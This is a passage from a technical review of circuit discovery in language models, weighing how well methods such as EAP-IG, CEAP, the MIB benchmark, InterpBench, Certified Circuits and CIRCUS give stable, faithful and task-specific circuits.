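Part of the overlap between tasks comes from EAP-IG's tendency to select MLPs. In the two Gemma 2 models, MLPs made up 93.5% and 98.5% of its circuits. Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components are MLPs. If two tasks each have a circuit of 23 MLPs, about a tenth of all components, the circuits must share at least 20 of them. Their Jaccard index is then at least 0.77 whatever the tasks are, well above a fixed threshold of 0.6.

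Circuits made of individual neurons within the MLPs were much more specific to their tasks, but different prompts for the same task had few neurons in common. The two methods' neuron circuits for the same task overlapped even less, at 0.16. Li and Subramani conclude that whole components are too coarse to isolate a task's mechanism and that neurons are too fine to describe the task in general. The low agreement between the methods at both levels suggests that choosing a better level of detail would not solve the whole problem.

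### When tasks really share components

The psychological scheme works best when the traits are clearly distinct. But two tasks may use the same parts of a model, in which case a good method should find similar circuits for both.

The best-known example comes from *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023), which reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium and then studied a task called Colored Objects. In this task, the model reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and has to give the colour of the pencil. The two circuits contained 32 distinct heads in total and shared 25 of them, a Jaccard index of 0.78.

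In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy an answer from the prompt. The IOI circuit also uses inhibition heads to rule out the repeated name, while the Colored Objects circuit instead uses three "content gatherer" heads to pass on which object the question is about.

An overlap of 0.78 from a single method could reflect a bias in that method, but Merullo and colleagues also tested for a shared mechanism by intervening on the model. GPT-2 medium gave the right colour only 49.6% of the time, and its inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. If the tasks share a mechanism, making these heads and one other IOI head behave as they do in IOI should help the model rule out the wrong colours. With this intervention, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the copying heads changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This is much better evidence of a shared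 mechanism than the overlap alone. Not all tasks share components, however, since they found essentially no overlap between the IOI and Greater-Than circuits known from GPT-2 small.

With a second method, the background level of similarity can help distinguish shared components from a method's bias. The values in this table are invented.

| | Method bias | Shared components |
|---|---|---|
| Same task, different methods | 0.45 | 0.80 |
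| Different tasks, same method | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Different tasks, different methods | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Someone who used only one method would see 0.60 in both cases. A second, independent method shows whether the tasks still look similar when the method changes. Campbell and Fiske's fourth requirement is useful for the same reason. If IOI really is closer to Colored Objects than to Greater-Than, every sound method should give that result. Campbell and Fiske also recommend including traits that should be unrelated, which is a reason to include Greater-Than in the matrix.

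Correlations in psychology are calculated over many people, while those for circuits are calculated over the components of one model. A component that many tasks need also raises the background level, because it makes the circuits for different tasks look more alike. For example, the connection from the input to the first MLP in GPT-2 small is often crucial.

Similarity in components is also an imperfect guide to similarity in function. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, then ran each circuit on the other tasks. Every pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of at least 0.25 for heads and MLPs, but often only 0.05 to 0.15 for edges. Overlap in components correlated at 0.86 with how well a circuit worked on the other task.

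However, most of that correlation comes from the easy cases, where circuits have almost nothing or almost everything in common. Moderate overlap predicted little. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category (such as gems for diamonds) had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which may be why it did better on the other task. A Jaccard index can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions.

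Two tasks can also appear to share a mechanism because they share an answer format. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) found that heads chosen on a symbolic task also had some effect on a version in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes or no answer, so the heads might help combine the evidence or only help produce the answer. The paper advises against assuming in advance either that a new pair of tasks will share components or that it won't.

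### Double dissociation

A more direct test of whether two tasks depend on different circuits is to damage each task's circuit in turn and measure performance on both tasks. If damaging each circuit harms mainly its own task, the result is called a double dissociation. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning to argue that two abilities depend on different parts of the brain.

Testing whether two tasks depend on different circuits requires ablating each circuit and measuring both tasks. Suppose ablating the IOI circuit lowers IOI accuracy from 99% to 40% and subject-verb agreement accuracy from 95% to 90%. The circuit may be specific to IOI, or subject-verb agreement may just be the more robust task, which almost any ablation would leave largely intact. If ablating the subject-verb agreement circuit then lowers accuracy on that task to 50% but IOI accuracy only to 94%, a difference in robustness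 can't explain both results.

Li and Subramani ran this kind of test on all six tasks. They measured how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit, then subtracted the average loss from ablating the other tasks' circuits. For circuits made of heads and MLPs, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. Ablating most of these circuits did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size and type, so their components clearly mattered, but they mattered about as much for other tasks. Replacing the components with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusion.

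Shared components can hide a dissociation. Removing the whole IOI circuit from GPT-2 medium would probably damage Colored Objects as well, because the tasks have 25 heads in common. Removing only the heads unique to one circuit is more informative, and some results from Merullo and colleagues come close to this. Preventing the content gatherers from reading the question reduced accuracy on Colored Objects to 35%, about chance for three colours. Disrupting the inhibition heads, which IOI relies on, slightly strengthened the preference for the right colour. A double dissociation would also require showing that the model can still do IOI without the content gatherers.

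Ablation tests whether a task needs a circuit, while running a circuit on another task tests whether the circuit is enough for it. Mechanistic Validity proposes a selectivity ratio for the second kind of test:

selectivity = (faithfulness on own task − faithfulness on other task) / faithfulness on own task

A selectivity of 1 means that the circuit doesn't work on the other task at all, and 0 means that it works equally well on both. Hanna and colleagues scaled their scores so that each task's own circuit gets 1. The selectivity is therefore 0.39 for the category circuit tested on capitals and 0.8 for the capital circuit tested on categories.

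A double dissociation can also fail when the circuits are different. If backup heads take over after an ablation, performance drops little on either task, and the test is inconclusive.

### How much of the matrix exists for IOI

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* (2026) sets out a matrix for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small that combines two tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, with two methods, activation patching and weight analysis. Only one of the six comparisons between different measurements has a value, an "estimated" Jaccard index of about 0.61 between the two methods on IOI. The page gives no source for this value and says that nobody has reported a systematic comparison of this kind. Elsewhere, Mechanistic Validity works through a similar comparison with an overlap of 0.67, but presents the numbers as hypothetical. The 0.61 should therefore not count as a measurement, so the matrix contains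 no measured comparisons.

The case study also has a table for double dissociation, with three circuits to ablate and four tasks to measure. Only one of its twelve cells has a value, an 87% drop in IOI performance after ablating the IOI circuit. This appears to be a mistake, because Wang and colleagues' 87% measures how well the circuit performs on its own, not how much performance the model loses without it.

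Other claims on the site are wrong. According to the site, nobody has tested whether larger GPT-2 models use the same structure, but Merullo and colleagues had found the circuit in GPT-2 medium by 2023. The site also gives the wrong title for Méloux and colleagues' 2025 ICLR paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, and credits it with finding alternative IOI circuits, although the paper was about small networks, not IOI. The site's general complaint is still fair, because nobody seems to have made the comparisons that its tables call for.

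Comparing discovery methods is difficult partly because, as *CircuitKIT* (2026) points out, researchers usually release each method as separate software with its own file format and built-in choice of ablation. Differences between the methods' results can then come from the ablations rather than the methods themselves. The *CircuitKIT* toolkit puts discovery and evaluation into a common format, which should make comparisons easier.

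A useful first matrix could cover IOI, Colored Objects and Greater-Than in GPT-2 medium, with EAP-IG, ACC++ and a weight-based method. This gives nine sets of scores and 36 comparisons: nine of the same task by different methods, nine of different tasks by the same method, and 18 that share neither. All three methods would need to score the same attention heads, and the methods that use prompts would need separate samples, with repeated runs to measure their reliability. If the work on component reuse is right, IOI and Colored Objects should have similar scores even when the methods differ, and Greater-Than should differ from both. If each method instead gives similar scores for all three tasks, but the scores differ between methods, the similarities come mostly from the methods.

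## Whether a higher score picks the better circuit

Circuit discovery methods that agree may still share a flaw. To learn whether a higher score means a better circuit, researchers therefore have to compare the score with something independent of it, such as a mechanism they built into the model or how well the circuit reproduces the model's answers on new prompts.

### Models with a built-in mechanism

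Researchers can compile a program into a transformer, but most of the resulting weights are zero, so a method may behave differently on it than on a trained model. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead used gradient descent to train 86 small transformers, each of which carries out a known algorithm with known parts. They assign the steps of the algorithm to particular attention heads and MLPs, then penalise the network during training if it breaks any of three rules:

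1. The network gives the right answer.
2. When an assigned part receives its activation from another prompt, the answer changes as the algorithm predicts.
3. When an unassigned part receives its activation from another prompt, the answer stays the same.

The third rule is their main addition. Networks trained without it still used unassigned parts to compute the answer.

Gupta and colleagues then tested the trained networks with other kinds of ablation. Only the assigned parts affected the output when activations were replaced with averages, but some unassigned parts also did when activations were set to zero. One likely reason is that the third rule allows an unassigned part to add a constant to the output, which zero ablation removes. So even a circuit built into a network can serve as the known correct answer only for some kinds of ablation.

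On 16 of these models, ACDC and EAP-IG found the true edges about equally well, while plain EAP did poorly. But Gupta and colleagues noticed that the models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the models obeyed the second and third rules perfectly. Such small gradients would handicap EAP, and ordinary models may not have them. In the model that Mueller and colleagues trained to do IOI through a known circuit, EAP ranked a true edge above a false one 73% of the time, and the standard version of EAP-IG did so 71% of the time.

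The models are also much simpler than GPT-2 small. Each performs a single task, and the IOI model in InterpBench has only 6 layers of 4 heads. Training discourages backup heads too, because a backup that restored the original answer after a swap would break the second rule. The benchmark is therefore closer to an easy case than to the "worst-case analysis" Gupta and colleagues call it, by which they mean that a method that fails on it will also fail on large models. A method could pass without dealing with redundancy, and as EAP shows, it could fail because of how the models were trained.

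### Equal-sized circuits in the wrong order

Geng and colleagues used ten InterpBench models and four tasks in ordinary language models: IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion and acronym completion. They started each time from a reference circuit, using the built-in circuit for InterpBench and the published circuit for the other tasks. They removed some of its components at random and added the same number from outside, which kept the circuit the same size. The IOI circuit has 963 edges, and they replaced either one edge or 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 75% of them, making 30 circuits at each level. These 180 circuits form 16,110 pairs.

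Each circuit received two scores. Its faithfulness was the KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Its behaviour score was the share of answers that matched the full model's on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, the behaviour score was instead the share of valid years. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness has the lower behaviour score.

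Geng and colleagues calculated faithfulness with three kinds of ablation. One of them, which they call resampling, uses activations from another prompt and is unrelated to the bootstrap. They always used this ablation when measuring behaviour. The table shows the share of edited-circuit pairs that were misranked and, in brackets, the average difference in behaviour for the misranked pairs, in percentage points.

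| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

A score unrelated to behaviour would misrank about half of the pairs. The circuit with the higher faithfulness under resampling is therefore usually the better one, but under zero ablation on Greater-Than, faithfulness ranks circuits no better than chance.

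Many of the pairs are easy to rank because they compare a lightly edited circuit with a heavily edited one. Among IOI circuits with only one edge replaced, resampling misranked 26% of pairs, but these circuits hardly differ in behaviour.

Most of the errors under resampling are also small. Across the four tasks, the misranked pairs had a median difference in behaviour of 1 point, and only 333 of the 2,879 differed by 5 points or more. Those 333 pairs are 0.7% of all pairs, compared with 6% for averages and 21% for zeros.

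A 1-point difference on 100 prompts may be due to chance. Suppose two circuits have nearly equal scores, but on 4 of the 100 prompts exactly one of them matches the model. The standard error of the difference is then about 2 points, so another 100 prompts could easily reverse the order. Geng and colleagues set no minimum difference, so their counts probably include many pairs in which neither circuit is clearly better.

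The score did worse on circuits from real searches. Geng and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, 30 times per task. Among circuits from the same method, resampling misranked between 13.2% of pairs (Edge-SP) and 24.4% (EAP-IG) on the four language-model tasks. These circuits are harder to rank because they resemble one another more than the edited ones do, and again only 0.7% of all pairs were both misranked and at least 5 points apart. So faithfulness under resampling works fairly well for rejecting bad circuits but poorly for choosing among similar ones.

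Using more metrics helps, but not enough to pick the better circuit reliably. Geng and colleagues also ranked the circuits by logit difference and by probability difference. All three metrics ranked the circuit with the worse behaviour higher in 1,354 comparisons between discovered circuits for the language-model tasks, and in 144 of these its behaviour was worse by at least 5 points. Their counts, pooled over the three ablations and leaving out ties in behaviour, show that KL divergence alone was right about 66% of the time, and that the three metrics were right 79% of the time when they agreed. The three metrics are computed from the same runs with the same altered activations, so they can easily be wrong together.

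### Whether the "better" circuit is better

The behaviour score, which serves as the criterion, also comes from a circuit running under ablation, so it too is distorted if replacing the signals outside a circuit distorts what happens inside it. When faithfulness is measured with zero ablation and behaviour with resampling, a misranking may mean only that the two ablations favour different circuits. This is expected, because the right circuit can depend on the ablation. Someone who trusted zero ablation could say that resampling had misranked the circuits.

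This objection doesn't apply when both scores use resampling, but the scores still measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 55% and "John" 45%. A circuit that gives "Mary" 45% and "John" 55% has the wrong answer, but its KL divergence from the model is only 0.02. A circuit that gives "Mary" 95% and "John" 5% has the right answer, but its divergence is 0.69. Neither score is wrong, because the first circuit is better at reproducing the model's probabilities and the second is better at reproducing its answer.

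Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures can differ, and ask whether the difference leads to worse choices in practice, and how much worse. In defence of their criterion, they report that the built-in circuits matched the model on 97% to 100% of answers, that the published IOI circuit matched on 99%, and that circuits generally matched less often as more of the reference was replaced. They also keep the criterion fixed, so any change in the rankings must come from the ablation used for faithfulness. They limit their claim to a failure to track behaviour and do not claim a failure to find the mechanism.

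This is a reasonable defence of the behaviour score as one test among several. The defence is weaker for the docstring task, where even the reference circuit matched the model on only 34% of answers. It also doesn't show that resampling is a better way to judge circuits than zero ablation.

The built-in circuits allow a check that relies less on the behaviour score. In one InterpBench model, all 30 circuits with three quarters of their edges replaced had higher faithfulness than the true circuit under zero ablation, although they matched the model on only 11% of answers on average. Under resampling, the true circuit never had lower faithfulness in 570 comparisons with circuits that had at least half of their edges replaced.

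Zero ablation may hurt the true circuit's score here by deleting constants that the model needs. Even so, anyone who used that score to look for the built-in circuit would have been led away from it.

### Restoring the model's own signals

To test whether context distortion causes misranking, Geng and colleagues selected 100 pairs of circuits in which the worse circuit ranked higher on faithfulness on both sets of prompts. The circuits in each pair differed in behaviour by at least 0.5 points. Most pairs came from searches that had returned either a better and a worse candidate or a candidate worse than the reference. Without changing the circuits, the researchers restored the intact model's signals to some of the ablated connections and compared faithfulness again. They tried up to 50 sets of signals per pair and counted a success only if the same set reversed the ranking on both sets of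 prompts.

They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals, typically 17 connections, was enough. The ranking of two circuits can therefore depend on a small part of what the ablation replaces.

It is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original error. If each set of signals had a 6% chance of reversing a ranking for any reason, 50 independent attempts would reverse it at least once 95% of the time. Checking the result on other prompts guards against a set that works only on the prompts used to find it, but not against rankings that are easy to reverse. Geng and colleagues ran no matched random controls. Applying the same search to pairs that faithfulness ranks correctly would help test this. If those rankings reversed almost as often, the result would show that the rankings are easy to reverse, not that restoring signals corrects them.

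### What the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark ranks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) ranks discovery methods instead of individual circuits. Mueller and colleagues ask each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and plot faithfulness f against the share of edges kept, k. They summarise the curve in two ways:

CPR = area under f, for k from 0 to 1

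CMD = area between f and 1, for k from 0 to 1

CPR measures how well circuits perform the task, so higher is better, while CMD measures how far they are from matching the full model, so 0 is best. Averaging over circuit sizes avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but it gives little weight to the small circuits that researchers usually want. If a method's circuits recovered nothing up to 2% of the edges (about 650 in GPT-2 small) and matched the model perfectly from 5% on, its CMD would still be only about 0.03.

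The table compares CMD with accuracy on the model that has a built-in IOI circuit. Accuracy is how often a method ranks a true edge above a false one.

| Method | Accuracy on the built-in circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching every edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP with averages | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
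| EAP-IG (blended inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG (blended activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

CMD easily separates most methods from a random ranking, but it doesn't order them the way accuracy on a known, built-in circuit does. Exact patching of every edge has the best CMD on GPT-2 small but the worst accuracy on the built-in circuit. Across the eleven rankings that Mueller and colleagues tested on both, the rank correlation between CMD and accuracy is only 0.12, or 0.50 if exact patching is excluded.

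Some of this mismatch has ordinary causes. The two columns come from different models, and a single built-in circuit gives a noisy measure, as the random ranking's 0.44 suggests. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing many edges together. They expected methods that use activations from corrupted prompts to beat those that use averages, because the benchmark scores circuits with corrupted prompts. CMD therefore partly reflects whether a method uses the same ablation as the test.

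The two MIB metrics also favour different methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report a competition in which three teams submitted eight methods. For CMD, they single out a method that selects a fixed proportion of edges with positive effects and the rest by the absolute size of their effects. For CPR, they found that a combination of four existing methods was strongest. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which presents that combination, claims the best overall result on both metrics. On the three model-task pairs where both methods have CMD scores, the combination has the better (lower) average, but the other method scores better on two of the three.

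On IOI in GPT-2 small, the combination has a CMD of 0.03 and a CPR of 2.43. These values can't come from the same circuits, because CMD can never be smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, which is 1.43 here. The edge scores must have produced one series of circuits that matched the model and another that far outperformed it. A good result on MIB therefore depends on how the edges are selected as well as on their scores.

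*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalises methods for correctly finding edges that work against the right answer, because including those edges lowers faithfulness. The penalty is fair if the circuit is supposed to match the model at that size. But a method can improve its CMD by adjusting the mix of positive and negative edges until their total matches the model, which doesn't show that it chose the right edges.

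Results also change from model to model. In the competition, a method that scores whole paths had a CMD of 0.02 for IOI in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen-2.5, not far from the random ranking's 0.72. The method with strong CMD scores had a CMD of 0.07 on multiple-choice questions in Gemma 2 and 0.45 in Llama 3.1.

Many score differences between the leading methods are only 0.01 or 0.02, and the published tables give no error bars. Later comparisons don't always add them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) averages the scores of one method, RelP, over three seeds but takes the other methods' scores from the original benchmark. MIB is therefore good evidence that some methods are much better than others on a given model and task, but it isn't good evidence for a general ranking of the best ones.

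### Validity without a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuits of a large language model, so researchers can only test indirectly whether a higher faithfulness score picks the better circuit. They could make known circuits harder to find by training models of increasing size that contain several of them, some with backup routes, and then measure how often a wrong circuit scores higher than the correct one. If the error rate stayed low as size and redundancy increased, it would be more reasonable to trust the score in a larger model. If it rose steadily, good results on small models would be weak evidence that the score works on larger ones.

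A second approach is to test each circuit's predictions on the intact model. Suppose two equally large IOI circuits differ in which heads carry the signal that "John" is the repeated name. A researcher would need to write down the predictions before seeing any results. For each circuit, the researcher could then run the whole model and swap the signal only in that circuit's proposed heads, as in an IIA test. If the circuit has the right heads, the answer should switch to "John". The rest of the model keeps running normally, so this distorts the context much less than ablating everything outside a circuit. Backup heads could still hide a real effect, so the test would need several kinds of intervention.

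Repeating this for many circuits would show whether those with higher faithfulness make better predictions. The circuits should come from several methods, and only differences larger than the measurement error should count. The number of circuits matters more than the number of pairs. Thirty circuits form 435 pairs, but only 15 if each circuit is used only once. The higher-scoring circuit would have to be the better one in at least 12 of those 15 pairs for the score to beat guessing at the 5% level.

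## Whether better discovery methods remove the instability

Some researchers try to make circuits more stable by scoring edges more accurately. Others repeat the search, or just its final selection step, and keep only the edges that recur. Both approaches have made circuits more repeatable in some tests, but those tests cover only some of the reasons circuits change.

### More accurate edge scores

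CEAP, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step, where EAP-IG weights them all equally. Both methods move from the corrupted input to the clean one in m steps. If a_0, a_1, …, a_m are the edge's activations along the way and g_0, …, g_(m−1) are the gradients at the start of each step, the scores are

EAP-IG score = (a_m − a_0) · (g_0 + g_1 + … + g_(m−1)) / m

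CEAP score = (a_1 − a_0) · g_0 + (a_2 − a_1) · g_1 + … + (a_m − a_(m−1)) · g_(m−1)

Suppose edge A's activation takes the values 0, 1, 4 and 5. The metric's gradient with respect to that activation is 0 between 1 and 4, and 1 on either side. Edge B's activation takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a gradient of 1 throughout.

| Edge | Effect of patching | EAP-IG score | CEAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
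| A | 2 | 5 × 2/3 = 3.33 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

EAP-IG ranks A above B, although B has the larger effect. This happens because most of A's movement occurs where the metric is flat, but EAP-IG counts that stretch as only a third of the path.

Wu and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that EAP-IG lacks a property they call additive order preservation. The property requires that, when the output is a sum of separate contributions, the one whose patching changes the output more gets the larger absolute score. CEAP has this property because, in such a sum, its score equals the effect of patching when the steps are small enough. In a real model, later layers make the contributions interact, so the output isn't such a sum.

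The property also doesn't guarantee that circuits will vary less between samples, because even the exact effects that Méloux and colleagues measured differ between prompts. With 100 prompts, exact patching would still swap the two nearly tied edges from the earlier example 24% of the time.

To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues compared the circuits from their four subsamples of 1,000 prompts, separately for each template. They used GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL, Pythia-160M and Pythia-2.8B on subject-verb agreement, IOI and Greater-Than. CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another about as much as EAP-IG's, or more. The results are graphed by model and template, so there is no single figure for the gain.

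These overlaps can't be compared with the bootstrap figures from Méloux and colleagues, such as 0.67 for IOI in GPT-2 small, because the prompts, sampling and circuit sizes all differ. Only the comparison between CEAP and EAP-IG on the same subsamples is informative.

CEAP takes about as much compute as EAP-IG for the same number of steps. But Wu and colleagues used 200 steps for both methods, while Hanna and colleagues used five, so CEAP's advantage may be different at the usual setting.

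The more stable circuits were not clearly more faithful. CEAP's circuits were more faithful on nearly all the agreement templates in GPT-2 XL, but the results for IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive. Wu and colleagues suggest that ablating the edges outside the circuit moves the activations off the path along which the method scored the edges. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. Scoring edges more accurately on the intact model can't prevent it.

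### Keeping the edges that recur

Statisticians have long had to pick a few relevant variables out of thousands. In 2010, Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann proposed stability selection, which runs the selection on many random halves of the data and keeps the variables that appear in at least a share π of them. If each run selects q of p variables on average, the expected number of irrelevant variables among those kept is at most

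q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

For example, if each run selects 200 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges and π is 0.9, the limit is 40,000 / (0.8 × 32,491), or about 1.5 edges.

This limit assumes that every irrelevant variable is equally likely to be selected, and that the selection does at least as well as guessing. Edges probably violate the first assumption, because an edge from a component with large activations can get a high score on many tasks. The limit also defines an edge as relevant if its true average score is high, so it does not protect against a biased score.

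*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* applies a related idea to circuits, using the bootstrap to find edges with consistent attribution scores before building the circuit. Arad and colleagues note that the sign of a score shows whether an edge helps or hurts performance. An edge that scores +0.02 on one resample and −0.01 on the next could be helpful or harmful, and a selection rule that favours positive edges would treat it differently each time.

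The same paper also replaces the usual greedy selection, which adds edges one by one, with integer linear programming, which chooses the whole set at once. It reports that its changes produce more faithful circuits. Those circuits may still differ from one dataset to another, and to measure that, someone would have to repeat the whole procedure on new prompts.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

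*Certified Circuits* (Anani et al.) adds a formal guarantee to the voting. It draws 1,000 random subsets of the dataset, deleting each example with probability p. It certifies a component as in the circuit if a statistical test shows that the component's probability of being included exceeds a threshold τ, and as out if the test shows that its probability of being excluded exceeds τ. It abstains on the rest.

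The guarantee covers up to r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = ln(1.5 − τ) / ln p, rounded down

If two datasets differ by r edits, the random deletion removes every affected example with probability pʳ, leaving identical data. A component's probability of entering the circuit can therefore differ by at most 1 − pʳ between the datasets. If that probability is above τ for one dataset, it is above 0.5 for the other as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, which gives the formula.

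For images, Anani and colleagues mostly use τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which gives r = 1 for a dataset of 50 images. After one edit, a component's probability could fall from 0.95 to 0.55. The component would still win a majority vote, but its probability would be below 0.95, so the procedure could abstain and drop it. The proof therefore shows only that the majority decision stays the same, although the theorem is stated for certified decisions.

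The method has been tried on one language model, GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the underlying search and 100 prompts per task. The table compares the circuits at their highest accuracy. IOI-Hard is a harder version of IOI, and the altered prompts contain distracting text.

| Task | Test prompts | EAP-IG accuracy | Edges kept | Certified accuracy | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | similar | 100% | 30% | 100% | 12.9% |
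| IOI | altered | 99% | 80% | 100% | 48.7% |
| IOI-Hard | similar | 100% | 20% | 100% | 12.5% |
| IOI-Hard | altered | 85% | 30% | 91% | 29.7% |
| Greater-Than | similar | 100% | 4% | 100% | 1.0% |
| Greater-Than | altered | 100% | 4% | 100% | 0.8% |

The certified circuits kept fewer edges without losing accuracy, although 12.9% of the edges in GPT-2 small is still about 4,200. Part of the reduction may come from how Anani and colleagues chose τ and p. They tried nine combinations and reported the most accurate one for each set of test prompts, choosing the smallest circuit when there was a tie. This selection probably had little effect, because the three combinations they plotted separately gave nearly the same results.

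The guarantees for IOI-Hard and Greater-Than are doubtful. Both tasks use p = 0.99, so a draw keeps one of the 100 prompts on average, and 37% of draws are empty. A certified edge has to appear in more than 85% of draws, which is possible only if the search also returns it for most of the empty ones. The paper doesn't explain how it handles empty draws. If it replaces them with new draws, the formula for r no longer applies as it stands. The IOI settings largely avoid this problem because they use p = 0.95, which keeps about five prompts per draw.

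Even the largest radius in these tests, 59 edits, doesn't cover a fresh sample, which could replace all 100 prompts. Whether certified circuits overlap more on fresh prompts would therefore have to be tested by experiment, and the language results cover only accuracy and size.

### An overlap of 0.973

The highest stability figure in *Certified Circuits* comes from image models. Anani and colleagues ran the procedure 40 times with different random seeds on each of 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Circuits for the same class overlapped by 0.973 on average, and even the least stable classes stayed above 0.95.

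They present this as an answer to the instability that Méloux and colleagues found. But the seed changes only which images each draw deletes, and the 50 images per class stay the same. The figure therefore shows only that 1,000 draws are enough to estimate the votes precisely. The underlying method makes no random choices, so without the voting it would return the same circuit every time on the same images, giving an overlap of 1.

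A more relevant test was to repeat the search on other kinds of images, such as the same objects in unusual settings. The certified circuits usually overlapped more with the originals than the ordinary circuits did, except on ImageNet-O, where the results varied widely for both. This is better evidence that voting helps when the data change, but the comparison used the circuit sizes at which certification improved accuracy most.

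The accuracy gains on images are also hard to interpret as faithfulness. Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because image models tend to misclassify them, the full model classified 7% of images correctly and the certified circuits 94%. A circuit that reproduced the model's behaviour would also have misclassified most of these images.

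Certification beat a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 draws, so the strict threshold helped beyond averaging alone. The extra computing time is modest if researchers store the scores for each example and reuse them. On an image model, 1,000 draws took about 2.4 times as long as a single search with stored scores, compared with 1,000 times as long without them. As with the bootstrap, this shortcut doesn't work for ACDC.

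### Surviving several thresholds

Parekh's method, CIRCUS, prunes an attribution graph under several settings. The graph maps how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Each setting has one threshold for features and one for edges, and the edges that survive every setting form the consensus circuit.

If each setting keeps everything that a stricter one keeps, the consensus is the circuit from the strictest setting. This happened on all 50 prompts when Parekh used three such settings on Gemma-2-2B. To avoid this, Parekh combined strict feature thresholds with loose edge thresholds and vice versa. With nine settings of this kind, the consensus matched the circuit from a single setting on 8 of the 50 prompts for Gemma-2-2B and on none of 20 prompts for Llama-3.2-1B.

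The paper's preprint describes the consensus as about 40 times smaller than the union of all the circuits, while its ICML abstract gives 28 times. The figure of 40 appears to come from a single example with 625 edges in the consensus and 25,478 in the union. That example used three nested settings, so its consensus was just the strictest circuit.

Influence retained is the total absolute weight of the consensus edges divided by that of all edges in the graph. It was 78% in the same example, and with nine settings it averaged 81% for Gemma and 89% for Llama. The ICML abstract gives 86% for influence retained. However, its success rates of 94% and 95% match the preprint's nine-setting results, where the consensus edges beat an equal number of edges ranked by influence on 47 of 50 and 19 of 20 prompts.

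Those success rates are weak evidence. The edges with the largest absolute weights would retain the most influence by definition, so the ranking that did worse must have used some other quantity. With five settings, the consensus beat random edges from the union on only 20 of the 50 Gemma prompts. The ICML abstract calls the retained influence causal, but the preprint says it is not a causal measure.

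Parekh therefore also tested the circuits by patching. Over 20 prompts, patching at the consensus circuit's locations moved the output by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random locations and 1.6 for locations with similar influence. Patching every location in the union moved it by 34.2 in one version of the paper and 22.2 in another, so the consensus produced either 57% or 87% of the union's effect. When the corruption instead swapped activations between prompts, the averages were 7.3 for the consensus, 3.5 for random locations and 0.4 for locations with similar influence, and the consensus beat random locations on only 12 of the 20 prompts. The chosen locations seem to matter, but these tests don't show that the individual edges are right.

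CIRCUS adds only 5.5% overhead to making the graph. The 16% in the ICML abstract is the overhead of another application, flagging doubtful model outputs for human review. But leaving out the edges that fail at some thresholds can discard a lot of influence. In the 625-edge example, the consensus carried 47% of the influence in the union, and 6,214 disputed edges carried 45%. This is a good reason to report those edges separately, as Parekh recommends.

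### Stable for the wrong reason

A method that returned the same 100 edges whatever the prompts would have perfect overlap across samples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a method could game the overlap score this way, and they check that CEAP's circuits are also faithful. That check rules out a useless fixed circuit, but not one made of edges that many tasks need. Comparing circuits for different tasks can detect this. If a new method raises the overlap between samples from 0.6 to 0.9 but also raises the overlap between IOI and Greater-Than from 0.1 to 0.8, much of its stability comes from choosing the same edges for different tasks. A fair comparison between methods also has to use circuits of equal size or correct for chance overlap.

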